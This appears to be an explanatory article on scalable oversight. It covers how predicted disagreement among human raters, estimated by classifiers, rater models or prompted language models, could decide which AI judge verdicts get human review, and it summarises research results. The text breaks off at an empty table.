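# Using predicted rater disagreement to decide which AI oversight cases get more human review

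## What does it mean to route cases by predicted disagreement?

Routing by predicted disagreement is a proposed way to decide which outputs of an AI system people should check. Companies that build chatbots and similar systems need more judgments than people can supply about, for example, whether an answer is helpful or breaks a rule. Language models acting as AI judges therefore do most of the rating, and people review a small share. Before any person rates an item, a model predicts how a diverse group of raters (people who judge items under given instructions) would split on it. Items with a large predicted split go to people, and the rest keep the AI judge's verdict.

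Routing cases by predicted disagreement is a form of scalable oversight, a term with two meanings. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses it for the problem of rewarding good behaviour that people can no longer judge efficiently, such as code they cannot check by reading. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also mean spreading oversight across a large number of inputs. Disagreement routing mainly helps with large numbers of inputs, and less obviously with behaviour that is hard to judge, since raters who all miss the same flaw will not disagree about it.

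### One item, from answer to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The chatbot drafts two answers. In one it says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and in the other it lists some methods. The pair comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied cases where raters preferred different answers.

An AI judge reads both drafts and picks the refusal. A forecaster, which may be the same model with a different prompt, then estimates what share of raters would prefer each draft. Suppose it predicts a split of 55% to 45%. The router, the rule that decides whether to settle or escalate each item, compares this split with a threshold and sends the pair to more raters, an expert, a debate or a body with authority to decide. If the forecast were 97% to 3%, the router would record the AI judge's choice instead.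 The review budget determines the threshold. If people can review one item in twenty, the router sends them the 5% of items with the most evenly split forecasts.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the rating is used. In training, the preferred answer shapes the next version of the chatbot, so picking a winner when raters split 55–45 trains it to favor one side. In evaluation, ratings are combined into scores that are used to compare models. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges still picked winners where people disagreed, and so gave lower scores to models that refused an unsafe request or asked the user to clarify an unclear one. In monitoring, the cases come from a system already in use, and sending one for more review may delay a decision that someone is waiting for.

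The closest published systems use slightly different signals. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had an AI judge check the same factual sentence 50 times. They used the share of valid runs that agreed as the judge's confidence and sent the sentence to people if that share was 0.62 or less. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, come closer to the proposal. They prompted one model to act as five content moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and tested whether the pattern of their disagreement predicts disagreement among human raters.

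### Putting a number on a split

A split is the share of raters who give each possible label. To rank items, a router has to turn those shares into one number. Three measures are common, and an example with ten raters answering yes or no can show how they work.

The most intuitive measure of disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn votes differ. If nine of ten raters vote yes and one votes no, two votes drawn with replacement are both yes with probability 0.81 and both no with probability 0.01, so they differ with probability 0.18. In general, this chance is one minus the sum of the squared vote shares, which is called Gini impurity. Entropy measures how much an observer who already knows the shares learns from one rater's vote. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels, and equals one bit for a fair coin toss. Variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share voting yes. *Can Reasoning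 Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure.

| Votes | Chance two draws differ | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9–1 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For yes-or-no questions, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the chance that two raters differ is always twice the variance and all three measures put items in the same order. With more than two labels, the order can depend on the measure. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) defines a simpler score, dissensus, as one minus the share of the most popular label. A 50–50–0 split is more contested than a 60–20–20 split by dissensus (0.5 against 0.4) but less contested by entropy (1 bit against 1.37).

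None of these numbers shows which side is larger. As Ni and colleagues note, a forecast that 20% of raters will say yes has exactly the right variance when 80% do. That error doesn't affect routing based on variance, but it makes the forecast wrong as a verdict.

Measured disagreement is less reliable when only a few people rate each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied doctors' gradings of AI health answers, where the typical case had only two graders. It measures disagreement as the proportion of pairs of raters who disagree, which for n raters is 2 × passes × fails ÷ n(n − 1). For ten raters, this gives 0.56 for a 5–5 vote and 0.2 for 9–1, slightly higher than in the table because no rater is paired with themselves. With two raters, it can only be 0 or 1. If the wider population of doctors were evenly divided on a case, two of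 them would still agree half the time, and the case would look settled.

This makes it hard to say how common contested cases are, meaning items that would substantially split a suitable group of raters. Borgohain and Mariathas report some disagreement on 22.5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues, who set aside ties and slight preferences, found diverging preferences on 39% of chatbot answer pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when six people scored how well programmers' notes described their code changes, all six gave the same score on only 8.5% of the notes. We can't use these figures to rank the tasks by difficulty, because six raters on a five-point scale have far more chances to differ than two doctors marking pass or fail.

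### Why raters split

Raters can disagree for several reasons. Some are careless. Others work from instructions that leave the question open, such as asking whether a post is offensive without saying whether swearing counts. Raters may also lack context, for example when they see only one post from a longer thread. Some know more about the subject than others. In their survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite work in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Raters also hold different values.

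In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) tried to count the causes of disagreement. A linguist assigned a main cause to each of 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about offensiveness. Raters' own beliefs and sensitivities were the main cause for 1,699 tweets, ambiguous language such as sarcasm for 503, missing information for 360 and carelessness for 12.

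That last figure is surely too low as a general guide. The dataset's makers had screened out poor workers, and a linguist reviewing the labels afterwards can catch only those that no attentive person would give. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four tasks. Such inconsistency changes the vote without looking like a mistake. About 40% of the tweets also fell under more than one category.

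The mix of causes is different for chatbot answers. Length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in their two datasets, and formatting to 20% and 32%. Requests that left the task unclear contributed to about a fifth. A router that escalated every case with a large split between raters would therefore use much of its human review time on differences in length and formatting, such as whether advice about a necklace should be 53 words or 356.

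For decades researchers mostly treated rater disagreement as error. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that every item has a single true label that nobody observes directly. It estimates those labels and each rater's error rate together, so any departure from the inferred truth counts as rater error. This is reasonable for deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but much less so for deciding whether a joke is offensive. In 2015 Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption of a single truth outright. In 2020 Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels on each of several thousand short language-inference items, most of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. With that many labels per item, a model could try to predict the split itself. Xu and Jurgens trace the models that followed, which predict the labels of individual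 raters or demographic groups, or the whole distribution of labels.

The older habit persists in tests of AI judges. He et al. report that software engineering studies commonly compare a judge with the median or mean of the human scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median is 2 whether six raters all give 2 or three give 0 and three give 4.

### Judge ignorance and lasting disagreement

A judge can arrive at a 50% forecast for two different reasons. Suppose it has to predict votes on whether a Swahili word means "head" or "tail". It predicts that Swahili speakers will be unanimous but can't predict which answer they will give, so it puts 50% on each. It also puts 50% on each answer to the pet question, but there it predicts that the raters will split evenly. Both forecasts have one bit of entropy. A single vote would be enough to settle the Swahili question, but even a hundred more votes on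 the pet question would leave the forecast at about 50%.

Judge ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about how the raters split, and more labels reduce it. Lasting disagreement, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in ratings that remains however many labels are collected. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by contrasting not knowing what a Swahili word means with not knowing how a coin toss will land.

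Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the relation as a sum:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

Here p is the raters' true split, which is unknown to the judge, m is the judge's average forecast of p, and y is the next vote. The left side is the total uncertainty about y. Lasting disagreement is E[H(p)], the entropy the judge expects the true split to have. Judge ignorance is I(y; p), how much the next vote would reveal about the true split. The equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 for the Swahili word and 1 = 1 + 0 for the pet question.

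To check that ignorance and disagreement can be estimated separately, Lail had an OpenAI model predict the rolls of 500 biased three-sided dice from short descriptions, then revealed up to ten rolls of each die in place of human labels. Estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052 as Lail revealed more rolls, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

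Dice are an unusually clean case. With people, "lasting" only means lasting while the item, the instructions and the pool of raters stay the same. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a health question multiplied the odds of a split between doctors by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Polling more doctors would not remove a split of that kind, but rewriting the question might. (The effect was real but small, explaining only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.)

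*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance remains no matter how much data we collect from the same source, and can be reduced only with data from other sources. For example, a thousand more ratings from one online crowd may reveal nothing about people who never join such crowds.

Lasting disagreement is not always principled, either. Lail's model also counts a rater's own inconsistency as lasting disagreement, because one label per person is not enough to separate it from a real difference of view. Wawer and Chudziak similarly object that the standard formulas use only the verdicts, so they cannot distinguish competing values from missing context or chance.

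### Why confidence is a different quantity

Routing cases by predicted disagreement differs from escalating the ones an AI judge is unsure about, because a judge's confidence usually concerns its own verdict. Suppose 60% of raters call a post offensive and 40% do not. A judge asked what most raters think can correctly answer "offensive" with 100% confidence, but that answer gives no information about the other 40%. A forecaster asked how raters will split would be correct to predict 60–40.

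Calibration, the usual test of a model's confidence, penalises a model that correctly forecasts how raters will split, because it compares the model's confidence with how often its top label matches the majority. On a set of items where raters split 60–40, a perfect forecaster puts 0.6 on the majority label and names the majority every time, so its calibration error is 0.4. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, ran this comparison on part of ChaosNLI. A forecaster with access to the raters' actual shares had an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary classifier. A standard correction then cut the classifier's error to 0.03, but its average distance from the raters' split only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. A developer could therefore fix a judge's calibration and barely improve its forecast of disagreement.

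More recent judges show a similar gap. Lail tested a model on ChaosNLI, which consists of items chosen for borderline agreement. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but its predicted splits were far from the raters' actual splits.

The probability that an answer is true is yet another quantity. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates this with raters who make independent errors. If each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so a vote share near 60% can accompany near-certainty that the majority answer is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) works through the alternative convention that an answer with 60% of the vote should be correct 60% of the time. Which interpretation fits depends on how raters' errors arise and whether the question has a correct answer.

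*Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) addresses a task with a confusingly similar name, predicting where an AI judge will disagree with human raters. This can happen even when the raters agree with each other, such as when ten raters choose one label and the judge chooses another. Still, the two kinds of disagreement tend to occur together. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models differ from people mostly on texts that also divide people.

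A single judge can give both a verdict and a prediction of how much raters will disagree. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train judges to report the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer answer B to answer A. A judge that reports 0.8 picks B and predicts that one rater in five will prefer A.

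## How can a model forecast how raters will split?

A forecaster usually learns from items that people have already rated, then estimates how people would split on new ones. Developers have tried four kinds. One predicts a disagreement score, such as the variance, directly from the item. Another predicts the whole split and computes the score from that. A third predicts how each individual rater would vote. The fourth needs no training because the developer asks a general-purpose language model what share of people would choose each label.

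| Method | Input | Training target | Output | Data needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | The item | The disagreement score of past items | One number | At least two ratings on each training item |
| Whole split | The item | The observed vote shares | A share for each label | One rating per item can be enough, though more help |
| Rater model | The item, plus a rater's identity or description | That rater's own label | One predicted vote per rater | Many labels from each rater, or a description of each rater |
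| Asking a language model | The item and the raters' instructions, sometimes with examples | None | Stated percentages, or a tally of sampled answers | No ratings to make the forecast, some to check it |

### Predicting which patients will divide their doctors

In the founding case, *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues set out to find patients whose doctors would disagree about a diagnosis, so that those patients could get a second opinion. They used photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease and a leading cause of blindness. A grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist, and the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed one on more than 20% of the images.

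The obvious method is to train a classifier to predict the doctors' grades, then apply a formula that measures how spread out its output is. If the classifier puts 60% on grade 2 and 40% on grade 3, the predicted chance that two doctors differ is 0.48. Raghu and colleagues call this uncertainty via classification. Their alternative, direct uncertainty prediction, can use the same images and formula, but it applies the formula to the doctors' actual grades and then trains a model to predict the resulting score from the photograph.

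This matters if doctors know things about a patient that the photograph does not show, such as age, symptoms and family history. Suppose two kinds of patient have photographs that look alike, but doctors unanimously grade one kind A and the other B. A classifier that gets only the photographs cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it outputs 50% A and 50% B. That is its best forecast of the next doctor's grade, but the disagreement score computed from it is 0.5, the highest possible with two labels. A direct predictor trained on the same patients has a target of zero every time, so it learns to predict no disagreement.

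The general argument takes two lines. Let p be the doctors' split on a patient given everything they know, x the photograph, and U the formula that turns a split into a score. Then:

classifier's score = U(E[p | x])

direct score = E[U(p) | x]

Here E[· | x] is the average over all patients who share the photograph. The classifier averages the splits and then scores the result, while the direct predictor averages the scores. All three measures in the previous section are concave, meaning that blending two splits gives a score at least as high as the average of their separate scores. By Jensen's inequality, the classifier's score is never lower than the direct one, and it is strictly higher whenever patients with the same photograph have different splits. Direct prediction is unbiased in the sense that its scores, averaged over all patients, equal the true average disagreement.

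Raghu and colleagues also showed that, when predicting the chance that two doctors differ, the error equals the variance of each grade's vote share among lookalike patients, summed over the grades. In the example, the share voting A is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.25. The share voting B has the same variance, so the error is 0.5, the classifier's entire score. If the doctors instead split 90–10 on one kind of patient and 10–90 on the other, the true disagreement is 0.18 but the classifier's score is still 0.5, an error of 0.32.

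This error is the same as judge ignorance. When the scores are computed as entropy, the classifier's score is the total uncertainty in Lail's equation and the direct score is the lasting disagreement. A router that relies on a classifier's spread will therefore escalate some items that are hard for the model but easy for people. A single reviewer could settle those items, so sending them to a debate or a large panel would waste the review budget.

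An unbiased predictor can still be wrong about every patient. If doctors split evenly on half of the lookalike patients and agree on the other half, the direct predictor gives all of them a score of 0.25, although the true values are 0.5 and 0. The guarantee of unbiasedness also assumes that the training scores come from the doctors' true split, but most of the retinal images had only one to three grades. With n grades, the observed chance that two draws differ is on average only (n − 1)/n of the true value, so a model trained on two grades per image learns to predict half of the real disagreement. This doesn't affect the ranking if every item has the same number of ratings. If the number varies, a developer can correct for it by comparing only pairs of different raters, as Borgohain and Mariathas did.

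### What the experiments found

Raghu and colleagues began with artificial data. In the simplest case, each point comes from one of two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and its label is the curve it came from. Points closer to zero are more ambiguous. The model gets only each point's distance from zero, not which side it is on. Both curves are equally likely at any given distance, so a classifier outputs 50–50 for every point and its score cannot rank them by ambiguity. The direct predictor can still recover the disagreement exactly, because the disagreement depends only on distance from zero.

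They then trained both kinds of model on harder mixtures of four or five curves. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random high-disagreement item above a random low-disagreement one. Chance is 50%. The direct models achieved between 63% and 75%, and the classifiers between 56% and 69%.

Direct prediction also did better where the theorem does not apply. In one test, the researchers blurred small photographs and drew noisier labels for the blurrier ones, so nothing that affected the labels was hidden from the model. On pictures of house numbers, the direct predictor scored 88.0% and the classifier 75.8%. On pictures of everyday objects, they scored 85.3% and 79.1%. The reason may be that it is easier to judge how blurry a picture is than to recognise what it shows.

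For the retinal images, Raghu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and labelled each image as high or low disagreement. Models trained to predict the raw score did poorly. The ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 73.4%. Training a small new network on its internal features, using only images with more than one grade, and adjusting its confidence raised that to 76.6%. The direct predictor reached 78.1%, so strengthening the classifier gained about twice as much as then switching to direct prediction. When disagreement was measured by variance, though, strengthening the classifier didn't help. Both versions scored 70.6%, while the best direct model scored 74.8%.

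The most demanding test used a separate set of images, most of which had more than ten grades, largely from specialists. Three doctors had discussed each image until they agreed on a grade. The models had to predict for which images the individual graders' majority grade would differ from the agreed one. The direct models scored between 79.8% and 81.0%, and the classifiers between 77.9% and 79.0%. Every direct model also beat every classifier in all of the several variations Raghu and colleagues tried, such as using the median grade instead of the majority.

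They also ranked the images by how far the individual grades fell from the adjudicated grade, and asked how many doctors it would take to produce a ranking as good as the models'. Using only the photograph, the direct models did about as well as five doctors' grades, and the classifiers about as well as four. The comparison if anything favoured the doctors, since their sampled grades were among those that defined the correct ranking. But this ranking is not quite a forecast of a split, because an image also counts as a hard case when ten doctors all give it the same grade and the adjudicators overrule them.

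Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the share of raters outside the majority directly from text, ranging from offensive posts to ethical dilemmas. Unlike in the retinal study, predicting this share mostly worked better than predicting a yes-or-no target. On two of the five datasets, the yes-or-no version gave the same answer for every item. Part of the reason may be that the yes-or-no target counted any dissent as disagreement, so 4–1 and 3–2 votes were treated the same.

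### Predicting the whole split

If a model predicts only a disagreement score, the router can see how contested an item is but not which answer has the most support. Forecasting the whole split gives both, and the developer can later change how disagreement is measured without retraining the model.

A split forecaster also needs less from the data, because it can learn from items with a single rating. A direct predictor can't, since one vote has no spread. If a thousand similar posts have one rating each and 300 of those ratings are "offensive", the split forecaster learns to forecast 30% for posts of that kind. But it can't learn from single ratings whether raters split 30–70 on every post or agreed on each one, which is the same problem as in the retinal study. Raghu and colleagues use the term "uncertainty via classification" for computing a score from a split forecaster's output.

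Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, compared the two approaches on three collections of offensive, hateful or toxic comments. One model predicted the variance of the ratings directly. Others predicted the share of raters who would choose each grade, and the researchers computed the variance from those shares as Σ pₖ(k − μ)², where pₖ is the predicted share choosing grade k and μ is the predicted average grade. The direct model had the lowest error in all three collections, though it tied with another model in one. The models that predicted shares also rarely gave a variance near zero, even where raters had agreed, as one would expect from the theorem.

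Yet the two approaches ranked the comments about equally well, and a router with a fixed review budget needs only a ranking. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that a model trained on variance alone may fit noise, because each variance is computed from a few ratings, while the full set of shares gives the model more structure to learn from. Developers could also avoid the bias in principle by using a model that forecasts several possible splits for each item, with a probability for each split. They could then score each split before averaging the scores, which is the order that direct prediction uses.

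For graded ratings, the choice of loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, also matters. The usual losses for classifiers ignore the order of the grades. Suppose every rater gives a comment 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. One forecast puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 1, and another puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 4. Standard cross-entropy penalises them equally because it depends only on the 70% given to the correct grade. But the second forecast implies far more disagreement, with a variance of 3.36 compared with 0.21 for the first. The true variance is zero.

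Earth mover's distance fixes this by measuring how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the forecast into the real split. Moving 30% by one grade gives a distance of 0.3, and moving it by four grades gives 1.2. Another option, cumulative cross-entropy, replaces the five grades with four yes-or-no questions: is the rating above 0, above 1, above 2, above 3? If the forecast puts 30% on grade 1 when it belongs on grade 0, only one answer is wrong, but if it puts that 30% on grade 4, all four are. In Zhang and Çöltekin's tests, earth mover's distance improved the rank correlation with real variance by only 0.01 to 0.02 over a loss that ignores order.

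A whole split can also show what kind of disagreement to expect. Zhang and Çöltekin define an opposition index for raters who gather at opposite ends of the scale:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of raters at the low end, the high end and the middle. The index is 1 when half the raters say "not toxic" and half say "extremely toxic". It is 0 when raters are split between one end and the middle, in any proportion, because nobody holds the opposite view. A router could use the index to send cases with opposing views to a debate and settle the rest with a few extra ratings, though nobody has tested this.

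### Modelling the people who rate

Rater models predict each person's vote, so they forecast which raters will object to a post, not just how many. If 40% are likely to object and most of them belong to the group that the post insults, a moderator may want to give their view more weight.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a model to predict how raters would split, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three people labelling each post. A shared network turns each post into a list of numbers, and 18 small output layers, one per rater, use those numbers to predict each rater's label. Each layer is trained only on its own rater's labels. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 labels, and their variance is the disagreement score. For example, a quarter of the people who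 rated a post asking whether the Democrats were guilty of treason labelled it hate speech, and seven of the 18 output layers (39%) predicted that label.

This score tracked real disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. But a model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. These results give little reason to model each rater if the router needs only a score.

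Giving each rater a separate output also requires many labels from each person. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 raters had given fewer than 1,000 labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. The rater model predicted the majority label better than an ordinary classifier for two of six emotions when everyone was included, and for four when those 29 people were excluded.

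Most crowdsourced datasets are much sparser than this. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people, most of whom had rated about 20 comments. Their model uses a method from film recommendation. It learns a list of numbers for each comment, each rater and each group that a rater belongs to, such as an age band or political affiliation, and then learns how these combine to produce a rating. This lets it use data from people who rate similarly when predicting the ratings of someone who has rated only 20 comments.

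The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many such juries from the pool and predicts every juror's rating. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also reports the share of juries that would have decided differently.

That share depends on the size of the jury as well as on how far raters split, so it doesn't measure the split itself. Suppose 60% of the pool would call a comment toxic. About 67% of randomly drawn 12-person juries would have a majority for "toxic", 16% would have a majority against, and the rest would tie. With much larger juries, nearly all would have a majority for "toxic", even though 40% of the pool disagrees. A router that escalated only cases with unstable verdicts would miss those where the verdict is stable but a large minority disagrees, so it should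 use the spread of the individual votes.

Gordon and colleagues found that knowing who the individual rater was improved predictions more than knowing the rater's groups. On a five-point scale, a classifier that ignored who was rating missed each person's rating by 0.90 points on average. Information about groups cut the error to 0.81, and adding individual identities cut it to 0.61. When moderators of online communities picked their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. A forecast of how people will split therefore depends on whose ratings are counted.

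The model in *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) predicts ratings from descriptions of raters rather than from their individual identities. Its input is a comment and a few sentences about the rater, such as their age, race and politics, whether they have seen toxic posts and whether they consider such posts a problem. A second model predicts which group the comment targets, so that the system can estimate how members of that group would rate it. This second model identified the targeted groups exactly in 58% of 100 hand-checked comments and at least partly in 81%.

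With the full descriptions, the average error in predicting the variance among raters fell from 1.16 to 0.78. Just three facts about a rater (their race, the social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem) predicted individual ratings as well as the full set of demographic questions did. This helps with privacy, since developers may not want to ask every rater about their sexuality or religion.

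The fall from 1.16 to 0.78 probably overstates what a router could gain. The model had descriptions of the people who rated each comment, and the text-only model did not. Fleisig and colleagues note that when only five people rate a comment, knowing which five helps a great deal. A router has to decide before anyone has rated the item. It may have information about the make-up of the pool but not about who will respond, so it would have to average over likely raters.

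The model may also have used the descriptions to learn some individuals' habits rather than anything about their groups, since more than 91% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to a single rater. In Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues' (2023) *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, adding layers for demographic groups to a rater model did not significantly improve its predictions of toxicity labels. The title refers to the mistake of inferring a person's behaviour from the average behaviour of their group.

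Results from Wan and colleagues call for similar caution. They added raters' demographic details to their direct predictor in two ways. Listing the details of everyone who had rated a post did not help. Pairing the post with one rater at a time raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 66.0 to 85.6 on a dataset of offensive posts, but brought no gain on a dataset about social norms. One rater's age and race are unlikely to reveal more about a group's disagreement than the whole group's details do. Wan and colleagues suggest that pairing helped because it repeats each post once per rater, which gives the model more training examples.

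Wan and colleagues also used their model to test whether a split came from the text or from the people who rated it. They ran each text with 140 invented rater profiles, covering every combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. The text is probably contentious if the predicted disagreement hardly changes across profiles, but if it changes a lot, the original raters may have been an unusual sample. One statement, that it is understandable to want to spend holidays with family, had a recorded disagreement of 0.5 but an average prediction of 0.04 across the profiles. Because these predictions reflect only what the model has learned about groups, they can justify collecting more ratings but can't replace them.

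Predicting each rater's most likely vote can also hide disagreement. Imagine ten raters who each have a 40% chance of calling a post offensive, depending on their mood. On average, four will say yes and six will say no. A model that outputs each person's most likely vote predicts ten noes, and therefore perfect agreement. Rater models can capture stable differences between people, but they miss each person's inconsistency unless they keep the probabilities.

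### Asking a language model for the split

All of these methods need past ratings of the right kind, and a company with a new task may have none. A large language model can offer a forecast anyway, because its training text already contains a great deal of argument about what is rude, helpful or true. There are several ways to extract one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes three:

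- **Token probabilities.** Before a model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each, and the developer reads these as vote shares.
- **A sequence.** The developer asks for 30 answers in a row and counts them.
- **Stated percentages.** The developer asks for the shares outright, and the model might reply with 31% for the first option, 4% for the second, 30% for the third and 35% for the fourth.

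A fourth way is repeated sampling, where the developer runs the same prompt many times and tallies the answers. The developer can also assign the model a different role on each run, as Wawer and Chudziak did with their five moderators.

A model's forecast is usually closest to real opinion when the model states what percentage of people would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for cases where a model can describe a group's split accurately but does not reproduce it when answering as a member of the group. Developers often train chatbots to give one good answer, but imitating a divided group requires varied answers.

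Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with repeated sampling in 120 paired tests on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. Their prompts included the human raters' guidelines so that a model could account for any vagueness in them. Stated percentages tracked the variance among raters better than sampling did in 95% of the tests, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

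The comparison was not quite even, because Ni and colleagues used a different question for each method. For stated percentages, they asked the model what proportion of raters would say yes. For sampling, they asked it ten times for the most likely human label. A model could correctly name the majority label all ten times, however close the split was. Sampling might do better if researchers asked each time for the answer of one randomly chosen rater, but ten runs would still only give shares in steps of 10%.

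Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that models' stated percentages were slightly too even, while their token probabilities were far too concentrated. They asked three openly available models to predict answers to the World Values Survey. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

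Forecasts that are too even can look accurate by accident. One of the models, OLMo, had almost no Mongolian text in its training data. When Liu and colleagues gave it the survey questions without naming a country, its stated percentages matched Mongolia's answers more closely than those of all but one of the 66 countries and regions. Both the Mongolian answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly over the options. A developer who tested a forecaster only on contested items could be misled in the same way, because a model that always predicts a roughly even split would do well. To be useful for routing, a forecaster must give more lopsided percentages on the items where people agree.

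A second problem is that when one model supplies both the verdict and the forecast, the two can conflict. In Liu and colleagues' survey tests, the option with the highest stated percentage also had the highest token probability on only 56% to 68% of questions. An AI judge could therefore choose answer A while forecasting that most people prefer B. Liu and colleagues propose averaging the stated percentages and token probabilities, weighted so that the top option usually matches the model's own answer. Across six models and three opinion datasets, this raised the rate of matching from 72% to 96%, but it made the forecasts somewhat worse, as the share of votes that would have to change to match the human split rose from 29% to 34%. A router can avoid this loss of accuracy by taking the verdict and the forecast from separate prompts, and it could escalate cases where the two conflict.

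## How accurate are these forecasts?

Forecasts of rater disagreement beat chance on most tasks researchers have tried, but they are far from precise. They do best on hate speech and negative emotions, and much worse on pairs of chatbot answers, which developers use to train chatbots.

Most studies report the correlation between predicted and observed disagreement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose people can review a tenth of all items, and that predicted and observed disagreement both follow bell curves. By a rough calculation, reviewing the items with the highest predicted disagreement would catch about 22% of the most contested tenth if the rank correlation is 0.3, and about 30% if it is 0.45. Random selection would catch 10%, so these forecasts would improve on chance but still miss 70% or more of the most contested items.

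### Offensive, hateful and toxic comments

In the three collections of comments that Zhang and Çöltekin studied, the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech, 0.34 to 0.39 for offensive language and 0.29 to 0.31 for toxic comments. All the models used the same small text encoder, MiniLM, so a larger one might do better. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations somewhat, since a variance computed from four or five raters is only a rough estimate. The hate speech posts had about 11 ratings each, which may partly explain why their correlations were the highest.

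Training specifically to predict disagreement added little. Zhang and Çöltekin trained a baseline model only on how the ratings divided between those above the midpoint of the scale and the rest. Its correlations were 0.44, 0.34 and 0.29, all within 0.05 of the best model's.

One published score makes the forecasts look much more accurate than they are. Every model had an F1 score of about 0.92 for predicting whether raters had disagreed at all about a toxic comment. But raters had disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of these comments, so a program that always predicted disagreement would also score about 0.92.

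The forecasts cluster in the middle of the range. On average, the models gave higher predictions to comments with more real disagreement, but they hardly distinguished moderate disagreement from severe disagreement. Their predictions of the opposition index, which measures how far raters gather at opposite ends of the scale, clustered in the same way. One tweet joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three raters said it was offensive and three said it was not, so its index is 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 1, the maximum. If two raters had chosen each end and two had chosen "maybe", the index would be 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 0.44. For comments with a true index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4, roughly the correct value for that even split. A router that started a debate only when the predicted index passed 0.5 would probably miss many of the most polarised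 cases.

Zhang and Çöltekin suggest three reasons: extreme opposition was rare in the training data, a few careless ratings can make a comment look polarised when it isn't, and some opposition comes from raters' ideology or experience, which a model cannot infer from the comment. More data would help with the first two problems, but the third limits any forecaster that uses only the text.

### Prompted language models

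Ni and colleagues tested larger models on a wider range of tasks. Their 60 set-ups combined five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with three styles of reasoning, two ways of expressing the split among raters, and prompts with or without worked examples. The models were DeepSeek-R1, smaller versions of it, and conventionally tuned models built from the same base models, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, on thousands of human-labelled items.

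The table shows the correlation between predicted and observed variance on 1,000 random items per task. The language models output percentages, which worked better than repeated sampling.

| Task | ModernBERT | DeBERTa-V3 | Best prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
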